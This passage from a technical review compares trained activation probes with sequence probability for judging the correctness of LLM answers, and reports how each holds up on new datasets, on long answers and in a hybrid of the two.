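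Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and compared them with the maximum sequence probability, which some papers also abbreviate to MSP. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are removed. The ratio is 1 if the answers are removed in a perfect order, 0 if the order is random and negative if it is worse than random.

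The table gives the results for Llama on three sets of short-answer questions. Sequence probability needs no training, so its result is the same in every column.

| Score | Trained on the same dataset | On a mix of other datasets | On one dataset, same task | On several datasets, different task | On one dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
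| Probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Probe on relative Mahalanobis distances | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe outperformed sequence probability only on the dataset it was trained on. On Gemma, it did worse even there, scoring 0.58 against 0.64, although an attention-based probe scored 0.66. The drop in the probes' performance depends partly on how the answers are graded. After training on several datasets from a different task, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its original result when a language model graded the answers, and 56% when an automatic consistency measure did.

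The hidden states still contain useful information on new data, because a new probe trained on that data can extract it. But the relationship between the activations and correctness changes, so the direction the old probe learned no longer fits. Stacey and colleagues also found that most layers did about equally well on familiar data, while the middle layers did best on new data. Testing a probe only on data like its training data would therefore not reveal that the last layer is a poor choice.

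Neither signal worked well on long answers. Sequence probability was no better than chance, scoring −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on data like its training data, but no method scored above 0.12 on new data.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found a similar pattern when they trained probes on 19 sets of features, including output scores, from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Raw hidden states and attention patterns did best on familiar datasets but lost much of their lead on others. More compact features, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a combination of entropy with the spread of hidden states across layers, held up better. However, Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, found that adding more general features to the hidden states did not consistently help.

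The two larger studies had conflicting results on probe design. Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally did worse on new data, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust, depending on how they were trained. Both studies tested fairly small language models, with at most 12 billion parameters.

Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on short benchmark answers to individual claims in longer texts about people, places, films and other subjects. On Qwen-3-8B, some of these probes were among the best methods. On Gemma and Llama, scores that need no training were often as good or better, and several combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance.

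### Choosing between a probe and an output score

Stacey and colleagues combine an activation probe with sequence probability. Their hybrid uses activations to measure the Mahalanobis distance between a new example and the probe's training data, and relies more on sequence probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than the probe or sequence probability alone, and 0.57 under the three largest shifts, the same as sequence probability. For long answers, it had no reliable alternative to the probe, and it did worse than the probe alone on familiar data.

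Access to the model's activations can also decide which method to use. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids hidden states because many language models don't expose them and because reading them can take a lot of resources. To get around this, Srey and colleagues passed the finished text through a second, open model and applied a probe to that model's activations. Their results suggest that the probe doesn't need activations from the model that wrote the answer.
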